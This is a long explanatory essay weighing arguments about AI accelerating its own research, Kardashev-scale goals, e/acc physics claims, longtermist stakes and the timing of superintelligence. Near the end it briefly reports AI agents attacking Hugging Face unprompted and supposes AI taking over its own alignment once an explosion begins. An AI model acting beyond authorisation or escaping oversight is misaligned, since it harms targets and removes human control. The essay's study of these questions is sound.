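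In a July note for METR on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham made a related distinction between how AI may accelerate research and whether the feedback is strong enough to keep the acceleration going. AI could double the speed of research, as a better programming language might speed up a software company, and the pace could then stay at the new level.

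### Cotra's and Dwarkesh's replies

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, replies that a doubling of overall progress means that AI is helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument goes in steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, making two. Progress at twice the rate makes four. Computation still contributes one, so software must now contribute three. Cotra puts the increase in software progress at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because she isn't sure how much of the speedup is due to AI.
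2. Software progress in turn comes from labour and from experiments. If they matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times the labour. Doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help just to keep going at the new pace. This brings her estimate to about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

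She compares this to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which she thinks no amount of hiring could have achieved. This tenfold speedup is close to the twelvefold gain the staff reported. She expects the models to help more as they improve, and says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

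Cotra's calculation could also support a sceptic's view. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, quadrupling the pace would take much more. By the same arithmetic, total progress would have to reach eight units, with software contributing seven. That would take 49 times the labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An explosion therefore depends on AI's contribution to research growing extremely fast, which may be happening. If the staff's estimates were right and kept doubling every few months, they would pass 49 after two or three more doublings. However, those estimates come from emoji votes in Slack, which are weak evidence for such a forecast.

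Dwarkesh Patel uses the example of mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the most famous open problems in 2026. He thinks AI research shares the features that made this possible. A computer can check many of the answers, models can practise thousands of times, and persistence helps because many easy ideas are left to try. AI already works at about ten times human speed, he says, and would also work nights and weekends, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person, according to Noahpinion.

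The comparison with mathematics works well for the parts of AI research with quick, checkable results, such as making code run faster. It is weaker for experiments, because a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish. Somebody also has to decide which runs should get the chips, and the models METR tested in November did poorly at tasks that needed judgment. Dwarkesh's argument gives a strong reason to expect a large supply of research labour, but less reason to think that a shortage of labour is what will limit research.

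### What would decide it

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, because that requires better models to supply more research labour, more labour to produce more research even if chips are scarce, and more research to produce better models.

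The report strengthened his belief in the first link most. On the second, he thinks a doubling of the pace without a shortage of chips refutes the economists who expected computation to be a severe bottleneck straight away, but he still finds it plausible that chips will run short later. On the third, he points out that a sceptic can't simply deny that AI caused the speedup. If AI didn't cause it, research must have become more productive for some other reason, which would suggest a higher return to research. (A new method can bring a burst of easy gains that soon runs out, though, so even this might not last.)

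The most direct test is the pace of progress over the next year or two. If AI's help compounds, Anthropic's progress should rise from about twice the old rate to three or four times, without faster growth in computation. If Naam is right, it should stay near twice the old rate or fall. It will take several models to see which is happening, because the current estimate is so uncertain.

A company could learn more quickly by giving some of its research teams many more AI agents, but no more chips, and comparing their results with other teams'. If the teams with more agents made few additional discoveries, computation would be the bottleneck, and the effective value of r would be well below estimates that ignore this limit. The agents' success on tasks that last weeks, including choosing what to work on, would show whether AI is taking over the stages of research that people still do.

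Outsiders can study public records of discoveries. In August, Cunningham and Nate Rush did this for METR, checking whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. The record for algorithms is the most relevant to an explosion, since the loop is supposed to produce better algorithms, but companies have good commercial reasons to keep their best ones secret.

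## How large a future does each camp have in view?

People in both camps often consider the future on the scale of stars. Verdon's circle measures it by the energy a civilisation captures, and longtermists measure it by the number of lives that energy could support.

### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified alien civilisations by how much power they use, to work out which kinds a radio telescope might detect. According to *Starry Messages* (2010), his Type I uses about 4 × 10^12 watts, as much as humanity used at the time. Type II uses the whole output of a star, which is 4 × 10^26 watts for the Sun, and Type III uses the whole output of a galaxy.

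The gaps between the types are enormous, so Carl Sagan filled them in with a formula in 1973:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is the power in watts, and log10 P is the exponent that turns 10 into P. For 10^26 watts the exponent is 26, so K is 2. A civilisation moves up one type each time its power use grows ten-billion-fold. Sagan's version also raised Type I to 10^16 watts, which puts it beyond humanity's present reach.

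Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 10^13.3, so K is 0.73. Sagan's figure in 1973 was about 0.7, and *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) gives 0.72 for 2012, so K has barely risen in half a century of industrial growth.

The table shows how long the climb would take at steady growth. A rate of 3 per cent a year is generous, since *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) puts the average for the industrial era at about 2 per cent.

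| Target | Power | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 10^16 W | 9 | 310 | 210 |
| Type II | 10^26 W | 42 | 1,480 | 990 |
| Type III | 10^36 W | 75 | 2,640 | 1,770 |

Nobody could settle the Milky Way in the 1,770 years given in the bottom row, because it is about 100,000 light-years across. According to *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), Kardashev assumed growth of only 1 per cent, so reaching Type II would take 3,200 years.

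Anyone who expects a Type II civilisation soon must expect an explosion in technology. Reaching that level within a century would require energy use to grow by 34 per cent every year. The slowest rate Hanson suggested for the economy after the next great transition was one doubling a month. If energy use grew that fast, the 42 doublings needed would take three and a half years.

The collectors would also have to be built, which takes more than cleverer software. Most proposals rely on machines that make copies of themselves, though nobody has built anything close to the machines they describe. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, calculated in 2013 that such machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors in about 31 years, with each batch of collectors powering the mining for the next.

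Most of the growth would also have to happen away from Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and 10^16 watts spread over the Earth's surface comes to about 20 watts per square metre. That is several times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. (Solar power adds less, because much of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.)

### Musk's prospectus

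Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired his AI company xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Scientific American reports that Musk signed a memo and posted it on SpaceX's website that day. In it, he proposed a million satellites that would work as data centres. Universe Today quotes him calling them "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Fortune (2026) quotes him writing that the company's mission was now "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe".

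The scale also appears three times in the prospectus for SpaceX's stock-market listing, by the energy writer Robert Bryce's count. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* (2026), the prospectus defines Type II as "a civilization that harnesses the full energy output of our Sun" and presents solar power in space as the only scalable way to meet AI's demand for energy.

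Musk's pay depends partly on this plan. Wang and Saini of Reuters report that one target is data centres in space with 100 terawatts of power. That is five times what humanity uses today, and it would raise K from 0.73 to about 0.81. Civilisation would still need to multiply its power use by nearly a trillion to reach Type II. The satellites may be a first step, as Musk claims, but using the Kardashev scale makes an ordinary, if very ambitious, business plan sound like the start of something much larger.

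In a passage quoted by Fortune, the prospectus also mentions the risk of extinction: "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." Musk wants people on other planets partly so that one disaster cannot kill everyone. A colony on Mars would help against an asteroid, but much less against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people there.

Andreessen's ambitions are much smaller. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" proposes raising everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiplying that by a thousand. If eight billion people started from American levels, the total would be roughly 10^17 watts, or a K of 1.1. His main figures are for a very rich Earth, though he also imagines a population of 50 billion or more and, eventually, settlement of other planets.

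### Verdon's argument from physics

Verdon gives a reason why civilisation should climb. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and bayeslord argue as follows:

1. Matter that receives a flow of energy rearranges itself to capture more of it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this process dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into entropy. Free energy is energy that can do work, and entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.
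3. Life replicates because more organisms use up free energy faster. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, since it finds patterns that lead to resources, and companies, states and markets do this on a larger scale.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help civilisation to find and use ever more energy, most of which lies beyond the solar system.

The *Notes* never mention Kardashev, but Verdon has often described the goal elsewhere as climbing his scale.

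England's work is serious physics, and Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, explains the equation behind the word "exponentially". Imagine a group of molecules changing from one arrangement to another and releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T. Then:

probability of the change / probability of its exact reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Here k is a constant of nature, and kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random jostling. If the change releases ten times that much heat, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Molecules that absorb energy, use it to cross a barrier and then release it as heat will therefore rarely cross back. Over time they may settle into shapes that look designed to absorb energy from that source.

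But the equation compares a change only with its own reverse. A broken egg almost never reassembles itself, but we can't infer from this whether eggs usually break or hatch. Marsh quotes an anonymous referee who made the same point about England's theory, that a path which absorbs more work need not be more likely than other paths from the same start. Comparing the likelihood of two outcomes requires knowing how easily the molecules can reach each one, as well as how much work they absorb on the way. England and two colleagues found a counterexample to the simple version of the theory. In their simulated chemistry, the molecules absorbed a lot of energy and changed irreversibly, but ended in states that were worse at absorbing energy than the ones they left.

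England also studied self-replication. *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) describes how he derived the heat given off by an RNA molecule that copies itself. Results of this kind set a minimum for the heat, because an irreversible change has to produce some entropy, but giving off more heat than the minimum does not produce more copies.

Verdon can find more support in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), a paper from England's group. It argues that systems driven by an outside source of energy tend to pass through organised states that are exceptionally good at absorbing and dissipating energy. But these states suit the particular source that drives them, and molecules adapted to one frequency of light do not seek out new sources, as a civilisation climbing the Kardashev scale would have to. A company can do so, but only because people run it and want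 it to grow, and England's equations don't represent anything like that desire. The *Notes* extend a result about molecules to capitalism by analogy, without deriving it.

### Why obey the universe?

Even if the physics did show that matter tends to capture more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help it do so. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals slide from what is to what ought to be. A reader of the *Notes* made the same point in a comment, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things.

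The *Notes* answer mostly by predicting that a society that tries to stand still will eventually lose to one that adapts, so a refusal to grow is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". This has some force, because a country that gave up growth might well end up at the mercy of one that had not. But the prediction only concerns what people must do to survive. It would still come true if the winners were machines that had no use for people, and most people would call that a disaster.

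The *Notes* also call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" and argue that keeping it going requires new sources of energy. That is a better answer, but it relies on the judgment that life and intelligence are worth preserving, which does not follow from thermodynamics. A longtermist could accept that judgment without any physics. The wording of the *Notes* also shifts from physics to values. Early on, matter converts free energy into entropy, but by the end civilisation converts free energy into "utility". The two are different, since a forest fire produces a lot of entropy but people could disagree about whether it produces any utility.

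The economist Samuel Hammond makes much the same criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024). He writes that he takes existential risk from AI seriously "not in spite of, but because of" his philosophical affinity with e/acc. He agrees that the physics of self-organising systems helps explain how economies grow. But he thinks people have good reason to be afraid if an impersonal process is pulling civilisation towards superintelligence and they have no special place in it. He calls e/accs and AI doomers "two sides of the same coin" because both expect an intelligence explosion that could end the human era.

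Hammond denies that the physics implies a duty. AIs could rearrange every atom in the solar system into one intricate crystal, an extremely improbable state of matter that would be of no use to anybody. He also finds some hope in the physics. Water has to freeze when it gets cold enough, but the crystals can line up in different directions. He thinks a society transformed by AI could likewise settle into any of several forms, some much better for people than others. He suspects that most of e/acc's followers expect AI to be a useful tool and haven't noticed that the doctrine implies otherwise.

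### Counting future lives

Longtermists begin with the same stars and ask how many people could live around them. Bostrom made the best-known estimates in his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Both give one figure for people with ordinary bodies and a much higher one for digital minds, which run on computers.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
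| 2003, biological | 10^13 stars in our supercluster of galaxies, with ten billion people around each | 10^23 people alive at once |
| 2003, digital | The same stars, each powering 10^42 computer operations a second, and 10^17 operations a second per mind | 10^38 minds alive at once |
| 2014, biological | Up to 2 × 10^20 reachable stars, a tenth of them with a habitable planet, and a billion people on each for a billion years | 10^35 lives in total |
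| 2014, digital | Computers around the reachable stars perform 10^85 operations before the energy runs out | 10^58 lives in total |

In the 2014 biological estimate, a tenth of the stars gives 2 × 10^19 planets, each with room for 10^16 lives of a hundred years, for a total of about 10^35 lives. In the digital estimate, a mind that needs 10^17 operations a second uses about 3 × 10^26 in a century, so 10^85 operations are enough for roughly 10^58 century-long lives.

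All four figures depend on civilisation spreading between the stars and finding nobody already there. The larger 2014 figures also depend on probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the probes would reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, roughly a thirtieth as many. The assumption about digital minds has a far larger effect, multiplying the total by 10^23. If a computer running a copy of a brain has no experiences, the digital estimates include no conscious lives.

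Even if digital minds have only a one-in-a-billion chance of being conscious, the digital estimate still gives an expected total of 10^49 lives, vastly more than the biological one. The most speculative assumption therefore determines the answer at almost any level of scepticism about it. Some longtermists accept this as a consequence of taking large numbers seriously, but it could also be a reason to distrust the method.

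In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes humanity's potential in terms of how long civilisation could last, how far it could spread and how good life could become. A typical mammal species survives for about a million years, the Earth should stay habitable for several hundred million years more, and some stars will shine for trillions. He estimates that humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. He also asks readers to think of the best moments of their lives and imagine a world in which ordinary life was at least that good.

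Ord uses "potential" for everything that humanity could still achieve, so people can protect it without deciding which future is best. A civilisation might keep the option of settling other galaxies and choose not to use it. Verdon's rule counts unused energy as a loss, so it leaves no such choice.

Many risk advocates don't use these numbers. For Hinton or Bengio, the possibility that AI might kill the eight billion people now alive is reason enough to want caution. Bostrom's totals matter mostly to people deciding how much present benefit to give up for safety, or how much is lost by delay.

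### Where the two measures disagree

Energy and wellbeing often rise together. Bostrom's digital estimate is itself a calculation about energy, with one more step that converts operations into lives. A galaxy full of happy minds would rank near the top for Verdon, Bostrom and Ord alike, which helps to explain why Torres finds their visions so similar. Other futures separate them:

| Future | Energy use | Lives | Wellbeing |
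|---|---|---|---|
| A galaxy of automated factories with nobody conscious | Enormous | None | None |
| A galaxy of conscious minds that mostly suffer | Enormous | Astronomically many | Terrible |
| Ten billion people who stay on Earth and flourish for a billion years | K of 0.8, if each uses as much as an American | 10^17 | Very high for each person |

The *Notes* dismiss the future of unconscious factories, claiming that "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones because consciousness is an evolutionary advantage. If true, this would bring the two measures closer together, but the *Notes* give no evidence for it, and a machine that did the same work without feeling anything would capture energy just as well.

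In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the happiness of each future life to a teardrop of joy and calculates that the tears could fill the oceans again and again. He adds that it is very important to make sure they really are tears of joy. His figure of 10^58 is therefore the number of lives that could exist, and the value of that future depends on whether those lives are happy or full of suffering.

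The long, quiet future on Earth is harder to judge. Someone who ranks futures by total wellbeing would place it far below a happy galaxy, because 10^17 lives is a tiny fraction of 10^58. Someone who ranks them by average wellbeing might rate the two equally. The future on Earth counts as stagnation on the Kardashev scale, even though it would contain about a million times as many people as have ever been born.

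The camps differ over efficiency even when everyone agrees about consciousness. *Kardashev's Conundrum* points out that the Kardashev scale ranks a wasteful civilisation the same as one that puts the same power to sophisticated use. If engineers could run the same minds on a thousandth of the energy, the civilisation's rating, K, would fall by 0.3 and nobody would be worse off. Verdon would presumably want to spend the savings on more minds, and so would a longtermist who adds up lives. But a longtermist could also save the fuel for later, because they count a life in a trillion years as much as one now. The scale would not count the saved fuel, since it measures only the current rate of energy use.

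## Does the cosmic future hinge on this century, and is that a reason to hurry or to wait?

The number of people who could one day live in other star systems matters to present decisions only if those decisions affect whether people ever live there. Many people in both camps think the coming decades or centuries will determine whether that happens. They disagree about whether this is a reason to build AI faster.

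### The hinge of history

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that people were gaining the power to transform themselves and their successors, and he gave AI no special role in this. He thought that if people acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

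In *The Precipice*, Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic test, in July 1945. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Humanity cannot run a risk that high for many centuries, so he expects people to either reduce it or succumb to it.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, ties the premise to AI and to this century. In a 2021 essay series on "the most important century", he argues that AI could automate science, set off explosive growth and lead to a galaxy populated by digital minds. The values of the first such society might last for billions of years, because its rulers need not die and could design it to resist change. Unlike Parfit's argument, Karnofsky's depends on AI arriving soon and speeding up research.

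Accelerationists, for their part, claim that a civilisation that stops growing starts to decline. Andreessen writes in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that societies, like sharks, "grow or die", and Verdon and bayeslord also warn against standing still. There is little evidence that decline is inevitable. People lived for most of history with almost no economic growth, and rich countries have grown more slowly since the 1970s without collapsing.

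*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a more careful version of the argument that Aschenbrenner published in 2020. It holds that humanity can already build doomsday weapons but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this period, so it might improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raised the risk for a while. The hinge premise then becomes a reason to hurry, provided people spend the new wealth on safety and growth doesn't produce something more dangerous first.

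### MacAskill's objection

MacAskill is a longtermist, but in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* he argues that we probably aren't living at the hinge, which he defines as the time when a person who wants to help the far future would most want an extra unit of money or effort to be spent. If civilisation lasts a million years, it will span 10,000 centuries, so the chance that ours is the hinge is about one in 10,000 before we consider any evidence. To raise that to even odds, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely if we live at the hinge as if we don't. MacAskill doubts that fast growth and new weapons are such strong evidence.

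He also argues that people's ability to influence the future has grown along with their knowledge. Somebody in 1600 who cared about the year 3000 might have done best to leave money to better-informed successors, and the same may be true of us. His conclusion is mainly advice to philanthropists to save more and spend less now.

Ord replied that MacAskill should not treat all centuries as equally likely to be the hinge. After extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, no later century can be the hinge, so early centuries are better candidates than late ones. The chance of such an event can be roughly estimated with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for events that have never happened. If humanity has gone through 2,000 centuries without one, the chance of one in the next century is about one in 2,000. That is small, but much higher than the one in ten million that MacAskill's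 method would give if civilisation could last a billion years.

Karnofsky's answer is that our time is visibly unusual. If the world economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, and there are probably fewer atoms than that in the galaxy. Rapid growth can therefore last for at most 82 more centuries. If the hinge falls somewhere in that period, the starting chance for any one century is about one in 80, which ordinary evidence could overcome. (The calculation is awkward for Andreessen, since a society that must grow or die will eventually have to die.)

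The case for acting now also does not depend on this century being the most influential in history, since even the fifth most influential could matter enormously. By 2025 MacAskill himself was arguing, with Fin Moorhouse, that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade and that some preparations could not wait.

### One percentage point against ten million years

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* begins like a case for acceleration, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. He estimates that settling them could support 10^23 biological humans at once. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would forgo about 30 trillion lives.

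He then compares delay with extinction. Let T be the number of years for which the future is usable, d the delay and p the chance of extinction. If every usable year is worth the same, the expected value of the future is proportional to:

(1 − p) × (T − d)

Suppose a delay lowers the chance of extinction by r. It is worth having as long as d is less than:

T × r / (1 − p + r)

If T is a billion years, p is 10 per cent and r is one percentage point, the limit is about 11 million years. Bostrom gives a round figure of ten million, which is 1 per cent of a billion. He concludes that anyone who wants the future to contain as much good as possible should care far more about whether civilisation survives than about how soon it expands.

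The result depends on a very long future in which every year counts equally. If people valued each year 1 per cent less than the one before, a gain of one percentage point in safety would justify a delay of only about a year. The result also assumes that the delay eventually ends and does not itself add danger.

That last assumption is the weakest, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation while it waits for safe AI. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these background risks against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. It finds that waiting is worthwhile as long as another year removes more AI risk than it adds background risk. By Ord's estimates, the existential risks other than AI come to roughly 7 per cent a century, or 0.07 per cent a year. So even someone who counts every future life should launch once another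 year of safety work would reduce AI risk by less than 0.07 percentage points, and need not wait anything like ten million years. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to the billion-year figure. A civilisation lasts that long only if its risk of extinction stays tiny for almost the whole time, and many estimates of the future's value omit this condition.

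In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, the expected length of its future is one century divided by that risk. The table shows how much longer civilisation could be expected to last if the risk this century were one percentage point lower.

| Risk in each later century | Expected length of the future | Value of one percentage point less risk now |
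|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Bostrom's result is in the bottom row. In the top row, where risk stays near Ord's estimate for this century, the same reduction in risk is worth five years. If risk stays constant, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, however high the risk is, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future that would be saved.

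To conclude that the stakes are astronomical, a longtermist must therefore believe both that risk is high now and that it will soon become very low for a very long time. Thorstad calls this combination the time of perils hypothesis and thinks its supporters have argued for it too weakly. Settling other planets would not protect people from a hostile AI. A friendly superintelligence might keep the other risks low, but then the long future depends on building one. Thorstad also objects that the estimates assume people will fill all the space available, although birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer.

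His argument reduces the totals a great deal, but perhaps not enough. Someone who gives the bottom row only a 1 per cent chance must still value a percentage point of safety at 100,000 years. To avoid that conclusion, one must either call the time of perils hypothesis almost impossible or, as many people would, refuse to let small chances of enormous outcomes decide the matter.

### If only people now alive count

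The calculation reverses on a person-affecting view, which holds that the people who matter are those who already exist. On this view, nobody is wronged if a galaxy stays empty, but everyone who dies while waiting for better medicine has lost something. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, records his point that this view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

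About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

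(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. That limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If AI medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

In the next model people can wait while safety improves. If p is the risk at the moment of launch, t years from now, a person alive today can expect to live for:

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p) × 1,400 years

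The first part is the time that person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years. The best waiting time depends on how high p is at the start and how fast safety work brings it down. With these figures it comes to:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
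|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

(A fall of 10 per cent means a tenth of the remaining risk.) The longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if safety hardly improves and soon becomes unnecessary if it improves very fast. Even in the case with a nine-year wait, the best time to launch under the model is when there is still a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies.

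Bostrom then argues that caring less about distant years favors a longer wait, unless life after AI would be so much better that impatience becomes a reason to hurry. Reluctance to gamble with one's life also favors waiting longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off favors a shorter wait, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

Bostrom's most useful addition is to treat the years before AGI exists separately from a possible pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety to improve quickly at the start of that pause, when researchers can finally study the real system, and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system for danger, the best launch date depends on the results.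 Developers should launch early if the system passes repeatedly and keep waiting if it fails.

He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might move the work to less careful countries or into military programmes, or let chips and algorithms accumulate, so that progress jumps when it resumes. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's acceleration "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote the life-years calculation as a reason to speed up, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Apparently it was Bostrom who replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. Bostrom's preface to the paper says that he had also planned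 to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left that out because of length. The paper therefore leaves half of the question unanswered, though *Astronomical Waste* had answered that half 23 years earlier.

### Accelerationists who accept the risk

In *Winning the power to lose*, Katja Grace (2025) wrote that AI risk puts most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. Some readers disagreed, including Adam Kaufman, who pointed out that some accelerationists understand the danger and want to go ahead anyway. They would accept a 50 per cent chance of death for a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence that does what people want, while others would refuse a 10 per cent chance of extinction for a 90 per cent chance of utopia.

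Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, said that his disagreements often come down to values. He asks how bad it would be if a slowdown delayed medicine that could have saved our ageing parents and billions of others. Logan Riggs, who puts the risk of doom at about 10 per cent, answered that roughly 1 per cent of people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. With Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year, the break-even point is about three quarters of a point. Michael Dickens replied that this holds only for someone who cares nothing for people not yet born. Barnett gives those people less weight because they are only potential people, whose existence depends on our choices.

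Another reader, Knight Lee, observed that the selfish case for speed has weakened now that AGI seems closer. A 60-year-old who expected it in 2070 had good reason to want it sooner. If it is due in 2030, the same person can probably wait until 2035, though people in their nineties or with a fatal illness can't.

One reader, lumpenspace, wanted speed for a different reason. He thinks doom, if it means a universe with no intelligence in it, is less likely with AGI than without it. He accepts that humans will probably lose their place as the most intelligent species, so he and Grace don't mean the same thing by a great future.

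### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for far less time than *Astronomical Waste* could justify. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. He wants the extra time because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody had asked them to.

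Amodei also explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. His argument resembles Bostrom's claim that time is most valuable once the real system exists, except that Amodei wants to use the time shortly before that point.

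By Riggs's rule, a two-year delay must lower the risk by two percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If Amodei is right that two years would reduce the risk greatly, the delay easily meets that threshold unless the risk is already very small. For someone who counts future generations, a far smaller reduction is enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. He still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism about reducing the risks more than he argues for it. Amodei's position depends mostly on that optimism, because a modest slowdown is enough only if a year or two of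 careful work can solve the problem.

Häggström thinks the slowdown AI companies propose isn't enough. He compares them to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50, when the only safe course is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 after Anthropic offered a waiting period. The company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Over six generations of models, that adds up to 12 weeks, well short of a year or two.

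An accelerationist can want a slower pace without sharing any of these fears. The writer Venkatesh Rao subtitled *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", after a military saying that hurried movements cause mistakes that waste more time than hurrying saves. By that logic, a company that has to stop for months after an accident would have got further by going carefully. This justifies only caution that saves at least as much time as it takes, which may be much less than safety requires.

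Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI development would help at all if an intelligence explosion is possible. If the explosion starts at some level of ability, AI will eventually reach it, and halving the pace might only move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he thinks nobody could organise one. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as the explosion begins, after which the AI would determine its own alignment. In MacAskill's terms, such a century would be decisive without being influential, because people living in it could do little to change the result.

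Smith is right that a slowdown can't remove the threshold, but people train the system that first crosses it, and the goals they give it may shape everything it builds afterwards. If waiting two more years made those goals even slightly more likely to be good, the delay would be justified for anyone who counts future lives, since two years are a negligible part of a billion years. For someone who counts only people alive today, the delay would have to raise that likelihood by about one and a half percentage points, because about 124 million people whom AI medicine might have saved would die in the meantime.

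His argument also applies only to the explosion. In his introduction to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, Smith writes that he sees a substantial chance of AI killing most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He grants that a slowdown could conceivably allow time to make laboratories more secure against that danger. Fist and Khan propose building the means now to slow AI research and deciding later whether to use them. Little would be lost if the fears prove exaggerated, but the plan works only if somebody recognises the danger before the research is moving too fast to slow.

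## Which AI enthusiasts reject superintelligence altogether?

Many people oppose a slowdown because they don't expect anything that would justify one. They want AI for much the same reasons people once wanted electricity, and they regard runaway machines as science fiction. Few of them reject all four premises, though, and some have accepted more of the premises as the technology has improved.

### Andreessen: mathematics and code

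In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He calls the idea that it might decide to kill everyone a category error. He says AI has no goals and will no more come alive than your toaster will, because it is "math – code – computers" and not an animal that evolution shaped to fight for survival.

He therefore denies that an AI could want power, but does not dispute that AI will be powerful. He hopes it will help people cure all diseases and travel to other stars. He predicts that if machines replaced all human labour, productivity growth would be "stratospheric", prices would fall to near zero, and a great many new industries would create new jobs.

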